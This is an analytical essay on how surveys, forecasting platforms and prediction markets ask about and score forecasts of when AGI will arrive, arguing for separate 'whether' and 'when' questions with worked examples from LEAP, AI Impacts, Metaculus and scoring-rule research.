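Researchers' dates have moved a lot between survey rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100. The 90% answer, which depends most on doubts about whether FAOL will happen at all, fell by half. Researchers may have become surer that FAOL is possible, come to expect it sooner, or both. AI Impacts summed up the December 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and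 sooner than we thought", though in that round the date for solving a Millennium Prize problem moved later.

### LEAP asks the questions separately

The Forecasting Research Institute did collect both judgments in the eighth wave of its LEAP panel, in spring 2026. Panelists gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100 and then, supposing that it would, the year in which they expected it. The median expert gave 80% for the first question. For the second, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying gives by-date probabilities:

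| By | Share of the when forecast | By-date probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts gave about a 40% chance that the event happens by 2050, because they gave an 80% chance that it happens and 2050 is their median date if it does. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast, which can lead readers to think the experts gave even odds for that year. The chance that the event has happened reaches 50% around 2057, when the forecast of its timing reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that it happens, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

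Adamczewski's pooled curve for the 2023 researchers reaches 80% in 2103, almost the same year as the LEAP experts' forecast, but it reaches 50% in 2073, about 16 years later than theirs. The two panels answered at different times, and LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers have differed less on whether transformative AI will arrive than on when, which a median year alone would not have shown.

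Medians taken across people do not strictly multiply, so the figures in the table above may be off. Suppose that three panelists give chances of 80%, 50% and 95% for "before 2100", and put 20%, 50% and 60% of their "when" forecasts before 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own probabilities for 2050 are 16%, 25% and 57%, with a median of 25%. The two methods agree if the people who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner, since the same person is then in the middle of both lists. That is plausible for AI, so 40% may be close. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

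### What the panel is forecasting

LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, not the probability that AGI exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote to the same post instead describes the milestone as outperforming top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Someone who pictured the best humans would have named later dates than someone who pictured the 90th percentile.

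A panel vote makes a vague event checkable, but it also adds ways to get a "no". A laboratory might have such a system and keep it for itself, or the panel might still disagree about the last few occupations at the end of the century. So the missing 20% includes worlds in which AGI, as most people use the word, exists.

Voting caused more serious trouble in an earlier question. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An update on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, credits the commenter titotal with fully explaining the error. The report now states that the average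 expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The objection is right, because two panelists can give the same expected share while disagreeing about how likely a majority for "rapid" is. One is certain that 2030 will look ambiguous and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid, so this panelist answers 23% but gives a majority no chance. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody would, which also gives an expected share of 23%. The eighth wave's AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because whether more than half of the panel agrees has a yes-or-no answer, and panelists gave its probability directly.

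Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was too fast. In it, AI handled roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and respondents had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected slower progress could still choose it as the "best matching" scenario. They could, but a list that starts with fairly fast progress still gives respondents a hint about what to consider normal. The slow scenario looks less extravagant after the mathematics results of 2026 than it did to those critics, but those results don't make the list a good one.

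### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose that half of a panel is certain that AGI will exist by 2040 and the other half is certain that it never will. The panel's average curve climbs to 50% by 2040 and stays there, although no member holds that view. A panel in which every member gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and no chance of arriving later can have the same average curve.

The average may still be the right number for some purposes. A government with no reason to trust one half of the panel over the other could sensibly plan on 50%. But someone commissioning research on the question would want to know whether the experts are like the first panel, with a disagreement that one good argument or experiment might settle, or like the second, with only shared uncertainty.

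Taking the median doesn't help. If 51% of the panel say "by 2040" and the rest say "never", the median probability for 2040 is 100%. If only 49% say "by 2040", the median is 0% for every year. One or two people changing their minds could therefore move the median from 100% to 0%.

The researchers' answers on FAOL look like this. Adamczewski plotted the respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found one large cluster near 0 and another near 1. For 2500, most gave probabilities near 1, but a significant minority still gave low ones. The HLMI answers did not split this way. Some of the FAOL split may come from the method, because half of the respondents gave no answer beyond 50 years and their later probabilities come from the curves. Adamczewski also notes that the answers change so much with the wording that one might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

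Researchers may not realize how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". Yet the middle 70% of estimates of the chance of HLMI within 40 years ranged from 10% to 95%.

Averaging whether and when forecasts separately can distort the combined probability. Suppose half of a panel gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80% chance of arriving before 2050. The other half gives 10% and 20%. Both averages are 50%, which multiply to a 25% chance of AGI before 2050. But the two halves' own forecasts imply chances of 72% and 2%, which average 37%. The simple average gives the doubters' dates as much weight as the believers', although the doubters were describing a situation they hardly expect. Weighting each person's when forecast by that person's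 whether forecast fixes this. The pooled when forecast then gives a 74% chance of arrival before 2050, and 50% times 74% is 37%.

### "Never" and "not this way"

People who think AGI is impossible are underrepresented in all these numbers, at least partly because some of them object to the questionnaires and don't answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences from which Müller and Bostrom drew their sample, refused to take part and told them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't answered, and three did. As a group, these three did not expect later dates than the other respondents, but their answers are no evidence about the remaining 25. Dreyfus's complaint has some force, because asking "by what year" treats arrival as the normal case, and adding a box marked "never" doesn't fully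 correct that.

The strictest argument for impossibility is that no machine could do what a mind does. Shannon answered it well by pointing out that the brain is itself a machine, which another machine could in principle imitate. Someone can accept this and still say that people will never build such a machine in practice, for example because they will never understand the brain well enough. At AI@50, 50 people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 19 said that we will never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and 15 said the same about its architecture. Unless many of the 50 skipped the later questions, most must have had some other reason, which they weren't asked to give.

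In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human intelligence rests on bodily skills and an everyday grasp of situations that nobody can write down as rules. This was a strong argument against the AI of the time, which consisted largely of written rules. Today's systems learn from examples, so defenders of the argument now have to show that learning can't supply such skills either. AI's recent results in mathematics and programming count against the broadest versions of that claim, but they have less bearing on claims about physical work or tasks that depend on years of personal experience.

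Like Dreyfus's argument, the most quoted skeptical finding of recent years is mainly about a method. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone in that 76% could still give AGI a 95% chance before 2100 by expecting a new idea to make it possible, so the finding doesn't show that experts don't expect AGI, though commentators sometimes cite it that way. Doubt about scaling is a reason to make the forecast of when AGI will arrive later and less certain, because nobody can extrapolate the arrival of a new idea. It lowers the forecast of whether AGI will arrive only to the extent that the idea may never come.

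Müller and Bostrom's survey results support keeping the two judgments separate. Almost a third of their respondents (32.5%) thought that methods "currently completely unknown" might contribute most to human-level AI, yet nearly everyone named years. Among participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% expected copying whole brains in software to contribute, while none of the most-cited authors did. The two groups' median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were only ten years apart, 2040 for the conference participants and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the methods people favored and the dates they gave.

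### A questionnaire that keeps them apart

A better survey would first define the event and specify whether it has to exist, be on sale or be in wide use. Then it could ask each respondent:

1. What is the probability that this happens before 2100?
2. Suppose that it does. By what years is there a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that it has happened?
3. Divide the remaining probability among these cases: it happens after 2100; it is impossible; it is possible but always too costly; laws or agreements prevent it; a war or other catastrophe disrupts science.
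4. Your answers imply a certain probability for 2050. Is that what you believe?

Surveyors already separate the two judgments when they ask about what comes after HLMI. Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" before asking how quickly much greater intelligence would follow. They did not include this assumption when asking when HLMI itself would arrive.

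Replacing "ever" with a distant date seems to change answers little. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and others for the chance of this within the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both versions, and the mean was 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least 5% for all time. For AGI the gap between "by 2100" and "ever" could be wider, and the "after 2100" case in the third question would measure it.

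The third question also makes surveys comparable. Suppose a respondent gives 80% to AGI before 2100 and divides the rest into 8% for later, 2% for impossible, 3% for too costly, 4% for prevented and 3% for disrupted. This person gives AGI an 88% chance of ever arriving. On the HLMI question's assumption that science continues, the 80% becomes 80/97, or 82%. If there is also no deliberate slowdown, it becomes 80/93, or 86%. Both figures assume that any disruption or ban would keep AGI from arriving before 2100. Researchers could then convert forecasts made under different conditions into one another, instead of only noting that the questions differ. "Too costly" is a separate answer because the definitions include cost. An AI that could do every job at ten times the price of a human worker would be neither HLMI nor AGI in LEAP's sense.

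The reasons also matter to policymakers. A forecaster who puts 20% on "prevented" is predicting what governments will do, which governments can change, whereas no law can affect whether the technology is "impossible". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasters ask how dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials can learn little about the effect of a decision from a probability alone. LEAP's eighth wave did part of this by also asking which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040.

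A longer questionnaire will lose some respondents. For this reason, Müller and Bostrom asked only four main questions, and 31% of the people they invited responded. AI Impacts ran a longer survey and got responses from 15%. Four questions about one event are still far fewer than the 39 tasks AI Impacts covers, though each of its respondents sees only four of them. Surveyors could save more effort by letting anyone who answers 0% to the first question skip the second.

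The fourth question would catch contradictions while the respondent is still there to resolve them, as it would have with the 30 people who said that no method would ever contribute. LEAP's eighth wave contains a less obvious possible contradiction. Its experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 22% chance that it will exist by then. Both numbers can be right, because Karnofsky's original idea was that AI could transform the world without being AGI, and because the 35% is an average while the 22% comes from medians. But some panelists may not have compared their two answers, and only they could say which answer to change.

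## How can forecasting platforms score the two judgments?

Surveyors collect forecasts about AI but seldom grade them. Forecasting platforms score every forecast against the outcome and publish the result. They could show who was right about whether AGI would arrive and who was right about when if they asked about the two separately, but most of their current AGI questions combine "late" and "never" into one outcome.

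### Date questions

Metaculus, a site that scores forecasts instead of taking bets, asks forecasters to answer date questions with a probability distribution over a range of dates. If the range has a closed upper bound, all of the probability must fall inside it, so nobody can answer "never". If the bound is open, forecasters can also put probability beyond it. One question with an open bound asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. It resolved as "> March 29, 2022", and the booster flew in April 2023. Another, in the *FOReCAst* collection, asked when George R. R. Martin would release the novel *The Winds of Winter*. It also resolved as beyond its upper bound, in December 2021, and the book was still unreleased more than three years later. On both questions, people who expected a delay and people who expected the event never to happen put their probability beyond the same bound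 and got the same credit.

Metaculus' best-known AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had about 1,900 forecasters in December 2026 and a median forecast of April 15, 2030. To meet its criteria, a single software system must pass several tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the AI by exchanging text, images and audio with the participants. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a system has met the criteria. A copy of the question on Manifold repeats them.

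In early 2025, the range of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran to December 2199, and forecasters put a 1.7% probability on later dates or never. That amounts to a 98.3% forecast on whether such a system will be devised by then. LEAP's median expert gave only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Metaculus' later horizon and different definition explain part of the gap. The form of the question may also contribute, because forecasters drawing a curve around the most likely years can easily neglect the far end.

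Old forecasts cause another problem. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, had a quarter of its probability on dates before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought a system had already qualified and only the ruling was missing. But Metaculus also keeps each forecast in place until the forecaster changes it. The site could apply the updating formula to old forecasts automatically.

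Manifold, where traders use play money, avoids an open-ended range of dates by counting every later year and "never" as the last year on offer. In its *AGI When?* market, traders buy the year in which an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. When someone asked what to buy if they expected no such AI by 2050, another trader answered that the market would resolve to 2049 if nothing had happened by the end of 2048. The page's headline figure is the average year, which is finite only because "never" counts as 2049. If traders gave the last option 10% and Manifold relabeled it 2099, the average would rise by five years although nobody had changed their mind.

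### Contracts with a deadline

Real-money markets usually collect less information from forecasters. On the exchange Kalshi, a contract pays out if an event happens before a deadline and pays nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly a by-date probability. Solflare, a crypto wallet that lists such contracts, describes one in *When will any company achieve AGI?* It pays out only if a company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, in those words. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* describes a narrower contract that depends on OpenAI's own announcement. Polymarket, a rival exchange, has a similar contract. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, approved users propose the outcome and a system called the Optimistic Oracle handles disputes.

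| Question | Figure | What settles it | Where "late" and "never" go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Median April 2030 (December 2026) | One system passes a set of tests | Both beyond the upper bound |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | An average year | An AI can pass a demanding Turing test | Both count as 2049 |
| Kalshi, any company | 73% before 2031 (June 2026) | A company announces AGI | Both count as "no" |
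| Kalshi, OpenAI | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) | OpenAI announces AGI | Both count as "no" |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | 12% before 2027 (June 2026) | OpenAI announces AGI | Both count as "no" |

Prices for several deadlines together give part of a probability curve. In June, the prices for an announcement of AGI by any company were 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The increase is seven percentage points for 2029 but only two for 2030, which would fit a belief among traders that a company will either announce AGI soon or quite possibly never do so. On that reading, the whether forecast is about three quarters. However, each contract trades separately, and a trader who spots a small error in the price for 2031 has to tie up money for years to profit from it, so a two-point difference is weak evidence about 2030.

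A contract on whether AGI will "ever" exist could settle as "yes" but never as "no", so sellers could only lose or wait with their money locked up. Few people would sell at a price near the probability they actually assign, and the price would be too high to serve as a forecast of whether AGI will ever exist. A contract on whether AGI will exist before 2100 would at least have a fixed end date.

### What the logarithmic score can separate

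Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0, one who gave it 90% scores −0.11, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the logarithmic score underlies every score on the site.

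For a forecast of a date, let g(t) be the density of the when forecast, meaning the probability per year that it places around date t. If the event happens at date T, the score is

ln p + ln g(T)

The forecaster's density for that date was p × g(T). Its logarithm is ln p + ln g(T), so a platform can report ln p as the score for whether the event happens and ln g(T) as the score for when.

If the event hasn't happened by the check date c, the score is

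ln(1 − p × G(c))

This is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "not by c", and it doesn't split into two parts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that the logarithmic score, extended to events that haven't happened yet, is still proper. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive it by merging all the probability a forecast gives to dates after c into a single outcome, "not yet", before scoring it. They show that no score based on such observations can distinguish between forecasts that differ only after c.

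Suppose Forecaster C gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Forecaster D gives it a 54% chance of ever arriving and is certain that, if it does, it will arrive by the end of 2030. Both therefore give a 54% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, both score ln(0.46), or −0.78, although C still thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive and D now thinks it never will.

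A later check separates C's score from D's. If C's when forecast reaches 80% by 2040 and there is still no AGI, C's score falls to ln(0.28), or −1.27, while D's stays at −0.78. If AGI arrives in 2035 instead, D scores minus infinity, having given that date no probability. Metaculus prevents infinitely negative scores by adding a small amount of probability to every date in the range.

Metaculus already scores its date questions this way. If the event happens within the range, the score depends on the probability density the forecaster gave that date. If it doesn't, the score depends only on the total probability the forecaster put beyond the bound, as in a yes-or-no question.

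### Patients who never relapse

Doctors face the same problem when some patients are cured and others will relapse later. Since the 1940s, statisticians have used cure models for this, which divide patients into people who will have a relapse and people who won't. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the standard form:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

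S(t) is the share of all patients who haven't relapsed by time t, p is the share who will eventually relapse, and S_u(t) is the share of those future relapsers who haven't relapsed yet. The cured patients correspond to "never". Since S_u(t) equals 1 − G(t), the right-hand side is 1 − p × G(t), the same expression as in the score for an event that hasn't happened.

The model can estimate the cured share only if doctors follow patients until nearly everyone who will relapse has done so. Until then, a patient without a relapse may be cured or may relapse later. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues call the two cases "observationally indistinguishable". Their main example is one arm of a leukemia trial with 261 adults, who counted as having an event if they relapsed, died or completed the initial treatment without going into remission. The last event came after 4.6 years, and follow-up lasted up to 7.3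 years. The curve had flattened by then, and the fitted model estimated the cured share at 32%.

When the researchers cut off the same data after one year, the curve was still falling. The fitted model implies that about 51% of patients had had no event by then, and that three in eight of those patients would still have one. Someone who assumed they were all cured would have overestimated the cured share by 19 percentage points. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) also warns that short follow-up can make the cured share look too large. But the error doesn't always go that way. In six cancer trials that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite, cure models' early estimates of average survival differed from later ones in no predictable direction.

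By their tutorial's rule of thumb, follow-up is long enough to accept the estimate if S_u(t)/S(t) is below 5%. For Forecaster C in 2030, the ratio is 0.4/0.46, or 87%. It doesn't fall below 5% until about 99.5% of the probability in C's when forecast has passed. By this standard, a platform would have to wait almost until C's last possible date before treating "not yet" as "never".

A medical trial observes hundreds of patients, so the flat part of the curve measures the cured share directly. AGI, however, will arrive once or not at all, and waiting will not show what its probability was. Platforms can only look for a flat part across many questions. The Japanese surveys come closest to providing one, because the share of unrealized topics stayed near 30% as the lists grew older.

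### Near misses and the double penalty

Scores can also be unfair to someone who gets the event right and the date slightly wrong. Suppose a forecaster says an event will happen in 2028 and it happens in 2030. If a platform checks each year separately, the forecaster has made two errors, one for 2028 and one for 2030, while someone who said the event would never happen has made only one, for 2030.

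The result reverses if the platform compares cumulative curves, which show whether the event has happened by each year. The forecaster's curve is wrong in 2028 and 2029. The "never" curve is wrong from 2030 to the end of the period, which is 11 years if the platform stops at 2040. The table also includes a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over 2028 to 2032, and it uses squared errors to score partial probabilities.

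| Forecast | Errors year by year | Errors on cumulative curves to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 for certain | 2 | 2 |
| 2028 to 2032, each year equally likely | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Never | 1 | 11 |

Yearly scoring is proper, and under it a forecaster who honestly spreads the probability over several years does better than one who says "never". But it gives no credit for being close, so a confident forecast that was two years out scores worse than a forecast that the event would never happen.

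Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how a model that predicts a storm but puts it in the wrong place loses points twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and again for predicting one where there was none. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) notes that an error of 10 km is enough to count as both a miss and a false alarm. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) reports that errors in time are also penalized twice, and that detailed forecasts are penalized more than blurry ones.

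*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for the average squared error when a forecast puts a wave-shaped weather pattern in the wrong place. The error is A² × (1 − cos φ), where A is the pattern's amplitude and φ is the displacement as an angle, with 360° for a full wavelength. Leaving the pattern out gives an error of A²/2, which is smaller once the displacement exceeds 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength. A 50 km displacement is a tiny fraction of a wave that spans a continent but a large part of a thunderstorm system, and the penalty for the thunderstorm is 1,600 times as large. AI weather models trained to minimize squared error therefore learn to smooth small storms away. A forecaster who wanted a good score under yearly scoring would similarly avoid naming years.

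Meteorologists reduce the penalty by counting a forecast as correct if a storm occurs nearby. The thunderstorm study accepts any storm within a window about 33 km wide, and Fye and colleagues similarly accepted dates within 30% of a forecast's length. But *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) finds that both scores, which use such windows, still favor overly uniform forecasts to some extent. Someone also has to choose the window's size. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) moves artificial weather events by known distances to study how far out of place a forecast can be before it scores worse than one that predicts no event, and calls for more work on what determines that distance.

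Cumulative curves need no window, but the platform's end date determines how much a mistake about whether the event happens counts relative to a mistake about when. In the example, "never" has 11 errors only because the platform stopped at 2040. If it had stopped at 2100, "never" would have 71 errors and the 2028 forecast would still have two. If the event had happened in 2036, the 2028 forecast would have eight errors through 2040 and "never" would have five. This is a good reason to score the two judgments separately.

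### A scheme with separate scores

A platform could start from LEAP's two questions, how likely AGI is before 2100 and when it would arrive if it does. It would grade the probability when AGI arrives or in 2100, whichever comes first, and the dates only if AGI arrives. In the meantime, it would score forecasts of nearer milestones.

Metaculus already has most of the features needed to score both judgments. Its conditional questions link a yes-or-no "parent" question to a "child" question, whose answer can be a date. If the parent resolves "no", the site annuls the child that assumed a "yes" and doesn't score anyone on it. If the parent were "Will AGI exist before 2100?" and the child's answer were the arrival date, the site would collect p and G separately.

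The table shows how Forecasters C and D would score under the scheme. It treats their chances of "ever" as chances of "before 2100", uses the logarithmic score for both judgments and divides the dates into only two periods, up to 2030 and after 2030. It also assumes the platform raises D's 0% for the later period to 1%.

| Outcome | C: whether | C: when | D: whether | D: when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
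| AGI by 2030 | −0.11 | −0.51 | −0.62 | 0 |
| AGI between 2031 and 2100 | −0.11 | −0.92 | −0.62 | −4.61 |
| No AGI before 2100 | −2.30 | no score | −0.78 | no score |

If AGI arrives by 2030, the two forecasters' totals are equal because both gave that outcome 54%. The separate columns show that C better predicted whether AGI would arrive and D better predicted when. For the dates, a score based on cumulative curves would penalize near misses less than the logarithmic score used here. A platform that used such a score should publish the whether and when scores side by side instead of adding them, since they would be in different units.

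In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, while the median expert gave 45.5% and 85%. The two groups were ten percentage points apart for 2100 and mostly disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Dividing each group's 2050 figure by its 2100 figure suggests that, supposing AGI came before 2100, the superforecasters gave a 27% chance that it would come before 2050 and the experts gave 54%, though dividing medians is only approximate.

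Platforms should include every open question in their provisional rankings, using the score for "not by c". A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can settle as "yes" in any year but as "no" only at the deadline, so every question settled before then is a "yes". Suppose seven of ten technologies arrive before 2100. A forecaster who gave each of the ten 99% will have lost only 0.07 points on those seven, while one who gave each 70%, which was exactly right, will have lost 2.5. When the other three questions settle in 2100, the totals become −13.9 and −6.1. If the rankings counted only settled questions, the worse forecaster would have led for 75 years.

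### The wait until 2100

No one forecasting today is likely to care much about a score they would receive in 2100. Traders don't always have to wait for the outcome, because they can sell at a profit once others come to agree with them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that this works only if information arrives along the way, which it mostly won't for the presidential election of 2100 until 2099. AGI is a better case because new evidence about it appears every month. Metaculus' median date moved about seven months earlier between October and December 2026. But that evidence is mostly about when AGI will arrive, and signs that it never will would build up slowly. Market prices would therefore be a better guide to the date than to whether AGI arrives at all.

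Metaculus gives forecasters very little credit for success on a long question that resolves early. It averages scores over the question's whole scheduled life and counts zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Without this rule, forecasters could exploit the fact that some questions, such as whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. They could forecast nearly 100% at the start and lower their forecasts towards the end. The AGI question opened in August 2020 and, in early 2025, was due to close in December 2199. If AGI arrived in April 2030 under that schedule, forecasters could earn points for only about 5% of the question's life, and one who had earned 100 points at every moment until then would finish with about five.

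The XPT rewarded long-run forecasts immediately through reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think hard now, but it also rewards them for making the same mistake as the rest of the group. The separate scores can't replace reciprocal scoring for outcomes such as human extinction, because no forecasters would be alive to receive a reward.

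Milestones are a better remedy because forecasts about them can be checked against events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommends tournaments on intermediate milestones. Possible subjects include AI completing software projects that last several weeks and the share of AI research that AI has automated. Benchmark scores are easier to check, but the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

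A good record on milestones may be weak evidence about AGI, as the AI Digest survey found for benchmarks. Platforms can find out which milestones matter by asking for conditional forecasts. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance if AI can complete such projects by the end of 2028 and a 20% chance if it can't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Their overall forecast is 45%, and it will move sharply when the milestone is resolved. Someone who answers 45% in both cases doesn't think the milestone is relevant to AGI. The most useful milestones are those on which people with early and late AGI dates make different predictions, because a result that both groups expect can't show which of them is right.

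### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

A forecast's score is only as reliable as the ruling on whether the event happened. XPT superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, yet in a later survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an economic transformation just as profound. Much of the difference probably comes from that definition, since Bostrom might apply a less demanding standard. Other answers in the survey were inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, although an event can't be less likely by a later date. The survey called this growth "transformative AI" in one question and not in the other, and at least some respondents seem to have responded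 to the label rather than the growth rate. A platform that showed forecasters both answers on one curve would reveal the inconsistency.

Exchanges avoid the problem by basing contracts on announcements, which anyone can verify. But a company may announce AGI for publicity when its system doesn't qualify, or keep quiet about one that does. Such contracts measure what companies will say, so their prices can't be used as the probability of AGI.

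A panel vote is closer to the event people care about. LEAP's majority vote is a workable model for settling whether AGI exists, but the date is harder to settle. If the panel votes every year, the first majority will probably come some time after AGI does, and the when score will favor late forecasts. It would be better for each member to name the year AGI arrived once a majority agrees that it exists, and for the median year to settle the date. Individual judges also need successors. Bostrom, for example, was born in 1973 and is unlikely to be available in 2100.

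Metaculus can also rule a question "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and it then gives no scores. This could bias the results for AGI, because the most likely reason for such a ruling is a system that many experts call AGI and many others don't. People who predicted that system would get no credit for it. Jonkers and colleagues assume that the reason a date is missing is unrelated to the date itself, which would not be true here. A platform could reduce the problem by publishing several definitions of increasing strictness and settling each one separately, so that a dispute about the strictest would not affect the others.

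### Gaming the scores

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for someone who wants a high score on each question. Someone who wants to beat other forecasters has other strategies. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who raises her score relative to the average by creating many puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. This tactic can work against Metaculus' Peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others, but not against its Baseline score, which compares each forecaster with chance. The Baseline score would therefore be the safer choice for a question that stays open for decades.

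Platforms can also accidentally make a score improper by using the forecaster's own curve to fill in the missing date of an event that hasn't happened. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores of this type on simulated data for which they knew the true distribution. In one set of tests, designed to exploit the flaw, three of the five scores ranked the true forecast last out of five. The scores that didn't use the forecaster's own curve ranked it first every time. A platform should therefore fix its check dates in advance and grade an event that hasn't happened by then as "not yet", without estimating when it will happen.

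Another weakness of contracts that depend on a company's announcement is that the company controls the outcome. The rules of the contract on any company bar people with inside information from trading, but they can't stop a company from choosing when to announce, and a few people inside it may know the date long before the forecasters do.
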